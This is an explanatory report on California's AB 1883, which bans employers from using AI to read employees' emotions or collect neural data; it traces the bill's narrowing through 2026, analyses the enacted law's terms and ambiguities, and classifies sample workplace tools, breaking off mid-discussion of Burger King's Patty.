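# AB 1883, California's law on AI that reads workers' emotions and brain activity

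## What AB 1883 is and what happened in July 2026

AB 1883 is a California law that bars employers from using artificial intelligence to read their employees' emotions or to collect data from their brains and nerves. Its author is Isaac Bryan, a Democratic member of the State Assembly from Los Angeles. The bill drew wider notice in July 2026, after the State Senate's privacy committee passed it by 8 votes to 1 on 29 June and its labor committee passed it by 4 to 1 on 1 July. *New bill aims to regulate invasive technology* (2026), a news report by the Bay Area radio station KALW, described a measure against technology that "tracks movements and infers sensitive personal information". That description fitted the bill as it had stood all spring, but the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September is much narrower. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

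The timetable explains the mismatch. In the week of the two votes, Bryan agreed to narrow the bill in response to complaints that it was too broad. The privacy committee still voted on the old text, dated 18 May, because there was no time to process the amendments before the labor committee's hearing two days later. The labor committee adopted the changes on 1 July. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), the news organization's page of the bill's text, votes and committee analyses, includes the staff analyses from both hearings. Staff wrote in both that the amendments "dramatically narrow" the bill. KALW reported that the bill would go next to the Appropriations Committee. It went there only after the labor committee's vote, so the broad version had probably been replaced by the time listeners heard about it.

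Some descriptions of AB 1883 still reflect earlier versions of the bill. As late as 24 August, the Senate floor analysis included Bryan's statement that the bill would stop employers from inferring workers' immigration status, health or likelihood of unionizing, although the bill no longer did this. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) prints the enacted text under a summary of an earlier version, which includes limits on facial recognition that legislators had removed. The authoritative text is Chapter 853 of the Statutes of 2026, the number the Secretary of State gave the bill when filing it as law.

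### Who backed it and who fought it

In the California Legislature, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsor is an outside group that promotes it. The main sponsor of AB 1883 was the California Federation of Labor Unions, the umbrella body for the state's unions. Staff of the Senate labor committee also listed Teamsters California as a co-sponsor, but other committees' papers list only the Federation. Unions representing nurses, teachers and firefighters supported the bill, as did a few privacy organizations, including Oakland Privacy and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse.

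Two coalitions opposed AB 1883. The business coalition included the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology industry group TechNet, and associations of grocers, hospitals, builders and growers. It argued that a flat ban on emotion tools would also prohibit legitimate uses, such as in-vehicle systems that detect unsafe driving. The public-employer coalition represented counties, cities, school administrators and special districts (local bodies that each run a particular service), and included the California State Association of Counties and the League of California Cities. Its members feared the bill would affect routine tools such as security cameras, door badges and workplace chat software.

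When the bill reached the Senate floor in late August, staff listed 38 organizations in support and 55 against. The 55 still included the Chamber, TechNet, the League and the counties' association, nearly two months after the bill was narrowed.

### Recording a worker and inferring something about one

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, traces workplace surveillance in the United States to the 1850s and the Pinkerton detectives, who infiltrated unions and enforced company rules. Henry Ford timed workers' motions with a stopwatch. Punch clocks and closed-circuit cameras came later, and computer monitoring spread from the 1980s. All of these methods were limited by the expense of paying people to watch the screens or read the logs. Software can now review every call and every frame of video.

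The law defines a "workplace surveillance tool" broadly, as any system, application, instrument or device that collects employees' data, communications, behavior or biometrics (measurements of the body, such as a face scan) by means other than direct observation by a person. The definition covers a camera in a warehouse, a GPS tracker in a delivery van and an app that logs working time in small increments, but not a supervisor walking the warehouse floor. The ban applies only when a tool uses AI on employees to infer emotion or to collect neural data.

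So the important question is what a tool does with the data it collects. A badge reader at an office door only records that a certain card opened the door at 8:57. Call-center software that processes an agent's voice and labels the agent as bored is inferring the person's inner state. No microphone can measure that directly, and the inference may be wrong.

The same device can both record people and infer their emotions. Staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, trying to work out what the state would have to police, gave the example of a security camera with AI that can detect a person's unease.

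Employers can buy tools that infer much more than mood. In a letter to the Assembly privacy committee, the unions cited KZero, which markets gait recognition, a technology that identifies people by the way they walk. KZero has promoted it as an aid to "identifying health risks in individuals". The unions also cited Perceptyx, which analyzes employee surveys. They said Perceptyx had claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" to show employers which groups of workers were most likely to organize. The spring versions of AB 1883 covered inferences about health, organizing and emotion. Of these three, the enacted law covers only emotion.

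Emotion recognition is software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, words or heart rate. In a call center, it can analyze the agent's side of the conversation during a call, including features such as tone of voice. When it detects a pattern it associates with low energy or impatience, for example, it prompts the agent to sound happier or show more empathy. It also counts these prompts. According to the unions, the insurers MetLife and Humana used a tool of this kind from Cogito, now part of the software company Verint, and supervisors received reports showing which agents had received the most prompts.

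Bryan used call centers as the main example on KALW and added that workers face these systems "usually without knowing they're being monitored in this way". An agent who sees the prompts presumably knows that something is analyzing the call, but could more easily miss the report to the supervisor.

Some products are close to the line between recording and inferring. In its coverage of the bill, HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, pointed to Burger King's "Patty", an AI assistant in employees' headsets that can pick out phrases associated with friendliness. The company told the Associated Press that it meant Patty to be a coaching tool, not a tracker of individual employees. A tally of phrases is a record, but if a manager's dashboard used that tally to label an employee as being in a bad mood, the label would be an inference.

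The other half of the law covers neural data, which is information produced by measuring activity of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that run to the rest of the body). Wenco, a company that focuses on mine safety equipment, sells a wearable band called the SmartCap that collects neural data. Its electrodes record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG), and software turns that signal into a measure of alertness and fatigue. The definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it does not cover the output of a dashboard camera that detects tiredness from a driver's drooping eyelids.

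Wenco markets the SmartCap as a safety device and tells customers that they own the data, which is stored in the cloud and feeds a reporting and monitoring application. Brain sensors also have uses less related to safety. Paired with algorithms, they can predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break, according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026).

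### How common the tools are

The committee papers on AB 1883 give many examples of the tools but few figures on how common they are. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the tools "increasingly common in the workplace" and cited named products and employers, but no survey. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had a practical reason to want a figure, because the state is a large employer and might have to replace some of its equipment. Its staff could say only that the cost would probably exceed $150,000 and would depend on how prevalent the tools were.

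The Assembly privacy committee's analysis includes one figure from 2025, taken from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Teramind, whose monitoring software can send alerts about a "toxic" tone in messages among many other functions, had more than 10,000 client companies. This is one vendor's worldwide total, and it doesn't show how many clients are in California or how many have switched on tone analysis. Teramind keeps its client list private. The figure shows little more than that a large market for monitoring software exists.

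More than a third of American workers were using generative AI to raise their productivity by 2025, according to a June 2026 report by the California Policy Lab, a research group, cited in the Senate labor committee's papers. This figure covers people who use AI in their own work and doesn't measure how many have an employer that uses AI to watch them.

The evidence on emotion recognition is even thinner. Executives at the consulting firm Korn Ferry wrote in June that it was turning up in more call centers, lobbies and offices, HR Dive reported. The technology writer Brian Merchant wrote in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026) that "a growing number of companies really try to do this". Neither estimated what share of employers use it. Cameras, badges and time-tracking are common at work, but this evidence doesn't show how many California employers will have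 to switch something off because of AB 1883. The number could be large in call centers and close to zero in most other places.

### From committee to signature

A California bill must pass both houses of the legislature, and the steps are much the same in each. Policy committees, which specialize in subjects such as labor or privacy, consider the bill's content. The appropriations committee then considers its cost. It places expensive bills on its suspense file, a holding list, and later decides whether to pass, amend or stop them. Bills that clear the committees go to a floor vote of the whole house. If the second house has changed the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence, before the bill goes to the Governor.

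Many of the session's workplace AI proposals ended on the suspense file. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had stopped Bryan's previous attempt, AB 1221 of 2025, at that stage. In 2026 it also stopped AB 1898 there, which would have required employers to notify workers about workplace AI tools. AB 1883 went onto the suspense file in both houses and came off both times, with amendments.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
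|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Assembly labor committee | 5–0 |
| 16 April | Assembly privacy committee | 11–2 |
| 14 May | Assembly Appropriations Committee, off the suspense file | 10–1 |
| 27 May | Assembly floor | 52–12 |
| 29 June | Senate privacy committee | 8–1 |
| 1 July | Senate labor committee | 4–1 |
| 13 August | Senate Appropriations Committee, off the suspense file | 5–2 |
| 28 August | Senate floor | 28–9 |
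| 30 August | Assembly concurrence | 56–8 |
| 30 September | Governor's signature | none |

These totals come from the legislature's official history. LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026) lists 29 senators in favor on 28 August instead of 28, but the bill passed either way. The Assembly approved the broad bill in May by 52 to 12 and the narrow one in August by 56 to 8, so the cuts gained a few votes at most.

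Newsom signed AB 1883 on the last day he could sign or veto bills, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) listed it that day as one of four workplace measures. Of the other three, SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. SB 951 adds information about AI to the advance notices employers must give before certain mass layoffs, and AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

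Employers have to comply with AB 1883 from 1 January 2027. That is the usual start date under California's rules, and it applies because the law sets no other date and has no urgency clause, which would have brought it into force immediately.

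## How the bill was narrowed between February and August 2026

AB 1883 began in February 2026 as a shorter version of AB 1221, Bryan's unsuccessful 2025 bill to regulate almost every device an employer could use to watch workers. It kept the earlier bill's list of prohibited practices and left out most of the rest. Amendments on 2 July removed five of its seven prohibitions, and changes in August narrowed who could enforce the other two and whom they protected.

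### AB 1221, the bill of 2025

AB 1221 would have required employers to send every affected worker a written notice in plain language at least 30 days before introducing a workplace surveillance tool. According to *Workplace surveillance tools* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an April hearing, the notice would have had to include what data the tool would collect, why the surveillance was necessary, which places and jobs it would cover, who could see the results and which employment decisions would draw on them. Employers already using such tools before 2026 would have had to send the notice by the end of January that year.

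Other clauses would have governed the data. Even with the names removed, an employer could not have sold it, or passed it to a software vendor without a contract to analyze it. Police would have needed a court order to get it. Workers could have obtained and corrected their data within five business days of asking. Employers could not have relied primarily on surveillance data to discipline or dismiss someone, and if the data contributed to such a decision, a human reviewer would have had to look for other evidence.

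AB 1221 also banned facial recognition, gait recognition, emotion recognition and the collection of neural data. Employers could not use surveillance tools to infer many personal facts, including immigration status, political beliefs, criminal record and credit history.

Business groups told the committee that much of this was unworkable. They said that telling workers where the cameras were could defeat cameras meant to catch thieves, and that the data rules might stop an employer from giving a former employee a reference. Many employees, they added, clocked in on phones that might have facial recognition enabled. Bryan agreed to allow facial recognition used strictly to unlock a device or open a secure area, and that exception carried over into AB 1883.

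An earlier bill, AB 1221, passed the Assembly's labor committee by 5 votes to 0 and its privacy committee by 10 to 1. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file on 14 May 2025 and held it there on 23 May. The history in LegiScan's *CA AB1221* (2026) doesn't include a reason. AB 1221 died on 31 January 2026 under a deadline in the state constitution, and Bryan introduced AB 1883 on 12 February.

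AB 1883 had no notice requirement, no rules on storing or sharing data and no limits on using surveillance data in discipline. In 2025, Governor Newsom had given legislators a reason to avoid notice requirements when he vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decision systems (software whose scores or recommendations assist or replace a human decision). He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Nobody involved has said on the record that the veto shaped AB 1883. AB 1898, which would have required 90 days' notice, ended on the suspense file in 2026.

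Bryan also replaced the long list of personal facts with a reference to the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), California's main law against employment discrimination. FEHA's list includes race, religion, disability, medical condition and sexual orientation. It leaves out political beliefs and credit history and does not name immigration status. The promise about immigration status in Bryan's committee statement therefore matched the wording of AB 1221 but not that of any version of AB 1883.

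### The seven versions

Readers can match most changes to earlier objections by comparing the bill versions on the CalMatters page with the committee analyses. These matches don't prove that the objections caused the changes, because the analyses rarely name who asked for an amendment.

| Version (2026) | Main changes | Who had objected or asked | Votes that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Seven prohibitions; workers may sue; penalty of up to $500 per employee for each violation | Based on AB 1221 | None on this text |
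| 12 March | Names more public bodies as employers | Nobody on record | Assembly labor 5–0 |
| 13 April | Targets uses instead of technologies; adds a safety clause; drops "per employee" from the penalty | Both coalitions | Assembly privacy 11–2; Assembly Appropriations 10–1 |
| 18 May | Limits the facial recognition ban to discipline and dismissal; exempts some federal aircraft and defense work | Business coalition, on facial recognition | Assembly floor 52–12; Senate privacy 8–1; Senate labor 4–1 |
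| 2 July | Removes five prohibitions; covers only tools that use AI; bans tools "capable of" the other two practices | Opponents of the bill's breadth | Senate Appropriations 5–2 |
| 13 August | Removes workers' right to sue; drops independent contractors | Business coalition; Fresno County, on lawsuits | None before the next version |
| 21 August | "Workers" become "employees"; "capable of" goes; the Labor Commissioner "may" enforce | Business coalition, on enforcement costs | Senate floor 28–9; Assembly concurrence 56–8 |

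### Spring in the Assembly

The March amendments changed little. They named charter cities and the University of California, among others, as employers under the bill. In the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), staff pointed out that the text still defined "agency" and "employment-related decision" but used neither term elsewhere. Both definitions were left over from AB 1221.

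At that stage the bill banned tools according to what they contained or could reveal. An employer could not use a surveillance tool that incorporated emotion recognition, gait recognition or neural data collection. It also could not use one that "identifies, profiles, or infers information about" workers engaged in activity the law protects from retaliation, such as organizing a union or reporting a violation. Both coalitions objected to the word "identifies". The business coalition wrote that a security camera "is going to capture whatever footage it captures" and cannot turn itself off during a strike. The public-employer coalition worried about routine tools such as door badges, partly because of the same word.

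On 13 April, Bryan rewrote the bill to focus on how employers use their tools. He removed "identifies" and "profiles", so the bill no longer covered a camera that merely filmed a picket line. It now prohibited employers from using a tool to make certain inferences or collect neural data. A new clause allowed tools that ensure safety, provided they contained no AI that made the prohibited inferences. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), staff concluded that the amendments seemed to address many of the concerns about banning surveillance tools. The committee passed the bill on 16 April.

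The April version was broader than the March version in one respect. The March version defined emotion recognition as AI that analyzes a worker's biometric data and physical state, such as facial expression, tone of voice, heart rate and skin conductance. The April version dropped that definition and banned any inference about emotional state. It therefore covered software that judges mood from the wording of a chat message, which the March version probably did not. Later amendments did not restore the definition.

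Similarly, in March the bill covered gait only as a means of identifying people. From April it covered any inference based on gait, so it applied to the logistics tools that the business coalition wanted to keep. Warehouses use these tools to study how employees move and to plan the layout or the work.

Facial recognition was still off limits for everything except opening devices and doors. The business coalition wanted to use it to find out who is in a building during an emergency, for example, or to spot thieves and missing persons. Amendments by the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which entered the text on 18 May, relaxed the rule. Employers could now use facial recognition unless they used it to make inferences about a worker for "firing, deactivation, or disciplinary purposes". (Deactivation is the gig economy's version of dismissal: a platform shuts the worker out of its app.)

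This seems to have satisfied part of the complaint. In March the coalition listed six kinds of legitimate use that it said the bill would block. The letter quoted in the California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), a floor analysis of the 18 May text, listed four and no longer mentioned emergencies or missing persons.

The May amendments also exempted surveillance that an employer needs to comply with federal law or a federal contract on developing aircraft or on products for defense, space and national security. No committee analysis names anyone who asked for this exemption.

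### The five prohibitions removed on 2 July

The May text still had all seven prohibitions, although the one on facial recognition was much weaker. Staff of the Senate privacy committee attributed the cuts to concerns about the bill's breadth but did not say who had raised them. The only opposing letter they quoted came from the public-employer coalition, which called this bill and others like it "too broad, too expensive, and too dangerous" for public agencies.

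One of the deleted clauses would have barred employers from using a surveillance tool to violate labor, safety, employment or civil rights laws, or to prevent compliance with them. Bryan supported it by arguing that eliminating all downtime through monitoring makes it hard for workers to take the breaks they are legally entitled to, and cited a US Senate committee's finding that Amazon's algorithmic quotas made workers move in unsafe ways. Those laws still apply, but the bill no longer adds a penalty for using surveillance to violate them.

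The ban on inferring protected activity was probably a bigger loss for the unions, because it would have made the surveillance itself a violation. Bryan had told committees that Whole Foods used predictive analytics to track which stores were at high risk of union activity. He also cited reports that Google had a system that alerted managers when someone scheduled an internal meeting with 100 or more employees. The enacted law does not address either practice.

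Legislators also removed the ban on using surveillance tools to infer a worker's protected status under FEHA. The business coalition had argued that the ban would cover information employees give freely. Staff surveys often ask about religion, health or military service, and the system that stores the answers might count as a surveillance tool. A video meeting of an employer's religious affinity group raised the same problem. As the coalition noted, workers who suffer discrimination can already bring a claim under FEHA, but FEHA requires an act of discrimination, and the deleted clause would have applied as soon as the employer made the inference.

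The bill also lost its ban on inferences from gait, which ended the dispute over warehouse planning. It lost its rule on facial recognition too, which had shrunk from a near-total ban in February to a limit on discipline and dismissal in May. In supporting that rule, the unions had cited an Uber Eats driver who sued after the company's facial recognition failed to identify them and the company deactivated their account.

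Only emotional state and neural data remained in the bill. The ban on emotion tools stayed, although the business coalition had specifically objected to it in its letter to the labor committee. The coalition did gain a new condition limiting the ban to tools that use AI. The spring versions had covered emotional inferences by any surveillance tool.

The July text also broadened the bill in one respect, by banning employers from using an AI tool on workers if the tool was "capable of" recognizing emotions or collecting neural data. Under the April and May texts, an employer could buy meeting software with a mood-detection feature and leave the feature off, because it was not using the tool to infer anything. Under the July text, this was arguably a violation. The amendments that did the most to narrow the bill therefore also brought back the problem that the April rewrite had tried to solve,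 and the problem remained until late August.

The safety clause also changed and no longer required a safety tool to be free of AI that makes prohibited inferences, which left the clause's exact scope open to argument.

### August: lawsuits, contractors and three small words

In its letter to the labor committee, the business coalition had also objected that the bill covered independent contractors, let workers sue, allowed cities and counties to pass stricter rules, and made the Labor Commissioner the main enforcer, at a cost to the state. Bryan conceded the first two points on 13 August.

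Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee described the changes as author's amendments that would "strike private right of action and make clarifying and technical changes". A private right of action lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public agency. Every earlier version had given one to workers and their unions, and removing it left enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The committee's published figures don't explain the change, because staff estimated the first-year cost to the Labor Commissioner's division at $2.6 million both before and after the amendments.

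One of the "clarifying and technical" changes removed a large group, independent contractors, from the bill's definition of a worker. Since February the definition had covered both employees and contractors. After the change, the bill no longer protected self-employed couriers or freelance translators at all.

The last amendments, made on the Senate floor on 21 August, replaced "workers" with "employees" throughout and added definitions to match. The bill now defined "employ" as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", the wording used in California's wage rules. Its definition of an employer no longer mentioned control over benefits or access to work, but it now named farm labor contractors, recruiters of foreign workers and companies that get their labor through a contractor. The California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, which advocates for farmworkers, first appeared among the bill's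 supporters in the floor analysis of 24 August. The timing suggests a connection with the farm labor wording, but nobody has confirmed one.

Two of the remaining amendments were substantive, though Senate staff summed them all up as "technical and conforming changes". The first removed the phrase "capable of", so that the ban covered a surveillance tool that uses AI on employees "for" recognizing emotions or collecting neural data. This returned the bill to the April approach, under which an unused feature does not break the law. The second made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional by changing "shall enforce" to "may enforce", which partly answered the coalition's complaint about costs. Bryan never conceded on local rules, and the law lets cities and counties give employees stronger protections.

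### The final votes and the signature

The Senate passed this text by 28 votes to 9 on 28 August, and the Assembly accepted the changes two days later by 56 to 8.

The staff analysis for the Assembly's concurrence vote was partly outdated. It correctly listed the removal of the right to sue and the change from "shall" to "may", but it still described a ban on tools "capable of" recognizing emotions. It also included Fresno County's objection to lawsuits by employees and to penalties of $500 per employee, although legislators had removed the right to sue on 13 August and the words "per employee" in April.

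Not all opponents kept up with the changes either. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reported that the private right of action had been removed, but the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), published on 4 September, reported that the bill would still let employees sue.

The Senate labor committee's list of opponents had more than 70 entries on 1 July, and 55 remained in late August. It is hard to tell how many opponents the amendments won over, because some groups may have left the list without changing their minds. The Farm Bureau, for example, was missing from the later list, but in a September article it criticized the bill for "severely restraining" safety and management tools.

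The bill went to Newsom on 10 September. The official history records the Governor's approval on the 30th without a signing message.

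## What the enacted law forbids and what it leaves lawful

AB 1883 adds sections 1580 to 1583 to California's Labor Code. Section 1580 contains the definitions, section 1581 the ban and section 1583 an exemption for some federal work. Section 1582 covers enforcement, including penalties of up to $500 per violation. An employer violates the ban only if the facts meet five tests:

1. The organization is an employer as the law defines the term.
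2. The people it monitors are employees.
3. It uses a workplace surveillance tool.
4. The tool uses AI on employees.
5. The use is one of the two that the law forbids: reading a person's emotional state or collecting neural data.

No court has interpreted these tests, because employers do not have to comply until 1 January 2027. The law does not direct any agency to define its terms in regulations. For now, the best guides to what the tests mean are the law's wording and the earlier drafts on the CalMatters page.

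### Employers and employees

Almost every organization with staff in California counts as an employer. The definition covers any person or government body that employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, even indirectly, and it has no minimum size. It also covers companies that get their labor through a contractor. If a staffing agency supplies agents to an insurer's call center, both the agency and the insurer probably count, even though the agents are on the agency's payroll. The company that makes the monitoring software is not the agents' employer, and the law does not stop it from selling emotion recognition in California.

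An employee is anyone an employer engages to work or knowingly allows to work. Job applicants appear to fall outside the law, because nobody has employed them yet. Employers already use such tools in hiring. Senate labor committee staff, drawing on a 2021 study from the University of California, Berkeley, described HireVue software that scored applicants on their tone of voice and choice of words in video interviews. An employer could apparently read an outside candidate's emotions during the interview but would have to stop once the person started work. The ban does apply when a current employee interviews for a promotion.

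The bill has excluded independent contractors since August, but calling someone a contractor in a contract does not make them one. The Labor Code generally presumes that a person paid for work is an employee. To rebut this, the business must show that the person works free of its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A call center that labeled its agents freelancers would probably fail this test. App-based drivers are less likely to be protected, because many of them are contractors under Proposition 22, which California voters passed in 2020.

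The law has no exception for consent. If an employee volunteers to wear a brain-sensing headset, or a union accepts one in a contract, the employer can still violate the law by using it.

### Surveillance tools that use AI

The definition of a workplace surveillance tool is very broad. It does not depend on why the employer bought the tool, so chat software counts even though its main purpose is communication. It also does not require the employee to be on the premises or on duty. The first drafts expressly included tools aimed at the public that could also monitor workers "passively". Bryan removed that wording in April, but a camera pointed at shoppers still collects data on the cashiers in the frame.

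The law also applies only to AI, which it defines as a machine-based system that can infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs. That definition includes ordinary machine learning but probably not a program that follows fixed rules, such as one that adds up keystrokes.

The ban applies only if the tool also uses AI "on employees". Call-center software that estimates customers' moods from their voices uses AI on the customers, so it is probably lawful. Its legality is less clear if it then rates agents by how angry their customers sound. The ban refers to "an individual's emotional state", not an employee's, so an enforcer could argue that the AI is assessing the agent by reading the customer's feelings.

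The law forbids an employer to use a surveillance tool "that uses artificial intelligence on employees for" either of the two purposes. It is also unclear whether "for" describes what the AI does or what the employer does with the tool. This rarely matters for emotion recognition, but it could for neural data. In a brain-sensing band, electrodes collect the data and software analyzes it. If the AI itself has to do the collecting, the manufacturer could argue that the band is lawful because its AI only interprets the signal. A court would probably resist this argument, because the neural half of the ban would then forbid almost nothing. A device that records nerve signals without any AI is lawful under either reading, though the spring drafts would have banned it too.

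The final wording lets employers own a tool with an emotion feature they never use, but some guidance still reflects the July draft, which banned tools "capable of" reading emotions. *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), a summary published by the human resources consultancy Employment Practices Solutions two weeks after the signing, describes a ban on tools that "can" recognize emotions or collect neural data. An employer that followed it would get rid of more software than the law requires.

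Before the signing, the law firm Wiley wrote in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* that the bill also restricted "other specified forms of workplace monitoring". The enacted law restricts no other forms of monitoring. The official digest printed with the law may have caused the confusion, because it puts "among other things" before the only two things the law forbids.

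### What counts as an emotional state

The law does not define "emotional state". Anger and sadness obviously qualify, but it is debatable whether stress, fatigue, attention and friendliness do. Employers can buy tools marketed as measuring each of those four.

Until April, the bill defined emotion recognition as AI that infers, predicts or modifies a worker's "internal emotional and behavioral state". Attention, and perhaps fatigue, could have counted as a behavioral state. The enacted law refers only to emotion, which suggests that it does not cover purely behavioral states. This is weak evidence, though, because Bryan removed the whole definition as part of a larger rewrite, and no committee analysis explains why he dropped the word "behavioral".

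Of the four, stress is the most likely to count as an emotion, because people ordinarily speak of it as something they feel. Fatigue is more of a bodily condition. The European Union's AI Act, which also restricts emotion recognition at work, excludes fatigue from the meaning of emotion in its preamble, but California's law has no equivalent passage. Whether attention counts depends on what the software reports. A webcam tool that records that someone looked away from the screen for four minutes describes behavior, but if it labels the person bored, it infers an emotion. Friendliness can likewise mean a feeling or just a way of speaking.

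Employment Practices Solutions read the law broadly, writing that it targets technology meant to show whether an employee is "concentrating, tired, or stressed". Bryan had used almost the same words in committee papers, but only about brain sensors. The description is accurate for those sensors because the ban on neural data applies whatever the employer hopes to learn. A webcam that measures concentration is not necessarily unlawful.

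The ban covers predictions as well as inferences about the present, so it applies to software that forecasts which employees will be miserable next month. Software that forecasts who will quit is predicting behavior, and is probably lawful unless it does so by estimating how people feel. Senate staff mentioned algorithms that predict whether workers will quit, become pregnant or try to organize a union, none of which is in itself an emotional state.

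### What counts as neural data

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity are clearly neural data. Data from the peripheral nervous system are harder to classify, because its nerves help control the muscles, sweat glands and heart, so almost any body sensor picks up some effect of nerve activity. The definition reduces this difficulty by excluding information "inferred from nonneural information".

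That exclusion probably covers skin-conductance sensors. They measure how easily a small current passes through the skin. This changes with sweating, which nerves control, but the sensors don't measure the nerves themselves. Bryan's first draft supports this interpretation because it listed skin conductance and heart rate among the signals used for emotion recognition and defined neural data separately. An employer may still violate the ban on reading emotions if it uses AI to turn skin conductance into a stress score.

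It is less clear whether the ban on collecting neural data covers muscle-sensing wristbands, whose electrodes pick up the electrical signals that muscles produce when nerves trigger them. A manufacturer could say that the band measures muscle activity, but a prosecutor could answer that the signal follows the nerve's activity so directly that measuring one amounts to measuring the other. The ban does not depend on the employer's motive, so the issue could arise even if a warehouse issued the wristbands only to let workers control a computer with small hand movements.

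HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work* counted facial expressions and voice characteristics as neural data. Those are nonneural signals, so software that analyzes them is unlawful only if it reads emotions.

### The safety clause

The law's most important ambiguity is in section 1581(b). It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of subdivision (a), which contains the two forbidden uses.

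The condition that starts with "if" may apply only to the word "otherwise". In that case safety is an exemption, and an employer may read emotions or collect neural data to ensure safety. But the condition may also apply to safety. Then the clause only clarifies that employers may use surveillance tools, for safety or anything else, provided the tools do neither of the two forbidden things.

Commentators have read the clause both ways. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), writing after the legislature's final vote, treated it as a clarification, telling employers that they could use tools for safety or other purposes if the tools fell outside the ban. HR Dive reported that the law would permit surveillance tools to ensure safety, without mentioning a condition, and HR Brew listed safety technology as an exception. None of the three discussed the other reading.

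The clause's history offers some support to each side.

| Version (2026) | Safety clause | Official digest |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Allows safety tools only if they have no AI that makes certain inferences, including emotional and neural ones | Does not mention safety |
| 2 July | Drops that condition and adopts the present wording | Describes use to ensure safety as exempt |
| 13 August | Unchanged | No longer mentions safety |
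| 21 August | Unchanged | Does not mention safety |

The July change is the best evidence for an exemption. The May draft expressly barred the use of AI to read emotions in safety tools, and legislators removed that limit. Courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that the legislature did not want the limit. The comma between "to ensure safety" and the condition that follows also supports an exemption. And the words "to ensure safety" would add nothing if the ban covered safety tools like every other tool.

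The July change may also have been only a drafting cleanup. The May condition listed many inferences, most of which the July amendments removed from the bill. Drafters may have replaced the list with a short reference to subdivision (a) and meant the same thing. The July digest is weaker evidence than it looks, because Senate privacy staff had already called the clause a "carveout" in June, when it clearly did not allow safety tools to read emotions. By mid-August the digest had dropped safety from its description of the exemption, although the clause had not changed.

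The clause's original purpose also supports reading it as a clarification. When Bryan added it in April, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said it was meant to make clear that the bill did not ban surveillance technology as such. California courts also generally read worker-protection laws broadly and exemptions from them narrowly.

Neither reading is clearly stronger, so an employer that relies on the clause to justify reading emotions takes a real risk. If a court did find an exemption, it could be broad, because the clause does not require the tool to be necessary or even effective. Fresno County opposed the bill, arguing that it could hamper the county's response to threats of workplace violence. Under a safety exemption, the county could perhaps use software that detects anger in employees' voices. It would have trouble defending the same software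 if supervisors also used the results in performance reviews, because that use is unrelated to ensuring safety.

### The exemption for aircraft, defense and space work

Section 1583 exempts surveillance tools related to developing aircraft for the national airspace, or to developing products or services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. The exemption applies only to operations covered by a federal statute, federal regulation or binding federal contract, and only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with that statute, regulation or contract.

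A company that develops a military cockpit could qualify for the exemption if its contract required brain measurements of the employees who test the cockpit. The company could not use the same sensors on its accountants, and the exemption would not apply if the company could meet the contract's terms without the sensors.

The exemption's list of subjects leaves out a lot of work done under federal rules. Trucking companies must follow federal safety regulations, but they are not exempt, because hauling freight is not developing aircraft or defense products. A contractor that answers phones for a federal benefits agency is not exempt either. HR Brew therefore overstated the exemption when it described exceptions for work "for or on behalf of the federal government". Employment Practices Solutions also overstated it by listing "industries subject to federal law or contracts" as exempt, which,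 read literally, would cover nearly every industry in the state.

### Seven tools

The conclusions below assume that the employer is in California, the people it monitors are employees, and the federal-work exemption does not apply.

| Tool | Verdict | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Call-center tone coach | Unlawful | High |
| Burger King's Patty, as the company has described it | Probably lawful | Moderate |
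| Camera that detects drowsy drivers | Lawful | Fairly high |
| EEG fatigue cap | Unlawful unless safety is an exemption | Low |
| Sentiment scoring of each employee's chat messages | Probably unlawful | Moderate |
| Keystroke logger | Lawful | Very high |
| Security camera with no emotion analysis | Lawful | Very high |

A tone coach that analyzes an agent's voice and prompts the agent to sound happier comes closest to what legislators had in mind. Bryan used Cogito's software as an example starting at the first committee hearing in March, and it still appeared in the Assembly's analysis of the final amendments. Calling the product a training aid would not exempt it, because the law has no exception for training. The vendor's best defense would be that the software measures only speech, such as how fast the agent talks or how often they interrupt. That defense could work for a product that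 did nothing else, but it seems very unlikely to work for one that detects a lack of empathy or enthusiasm from the agent's tone.

Patty, Burger King's headset assistant, is a harder case. It picks out friendly phrases, according to the Associated Press account that HR Dive relayed. The headset collects employees' communications, so it is a surveillance tool, and the company calls the assistant AI. A franchisee that runs the restaurant is an employer, and so is Burger King if it has some control over pay, hours or working conditions.

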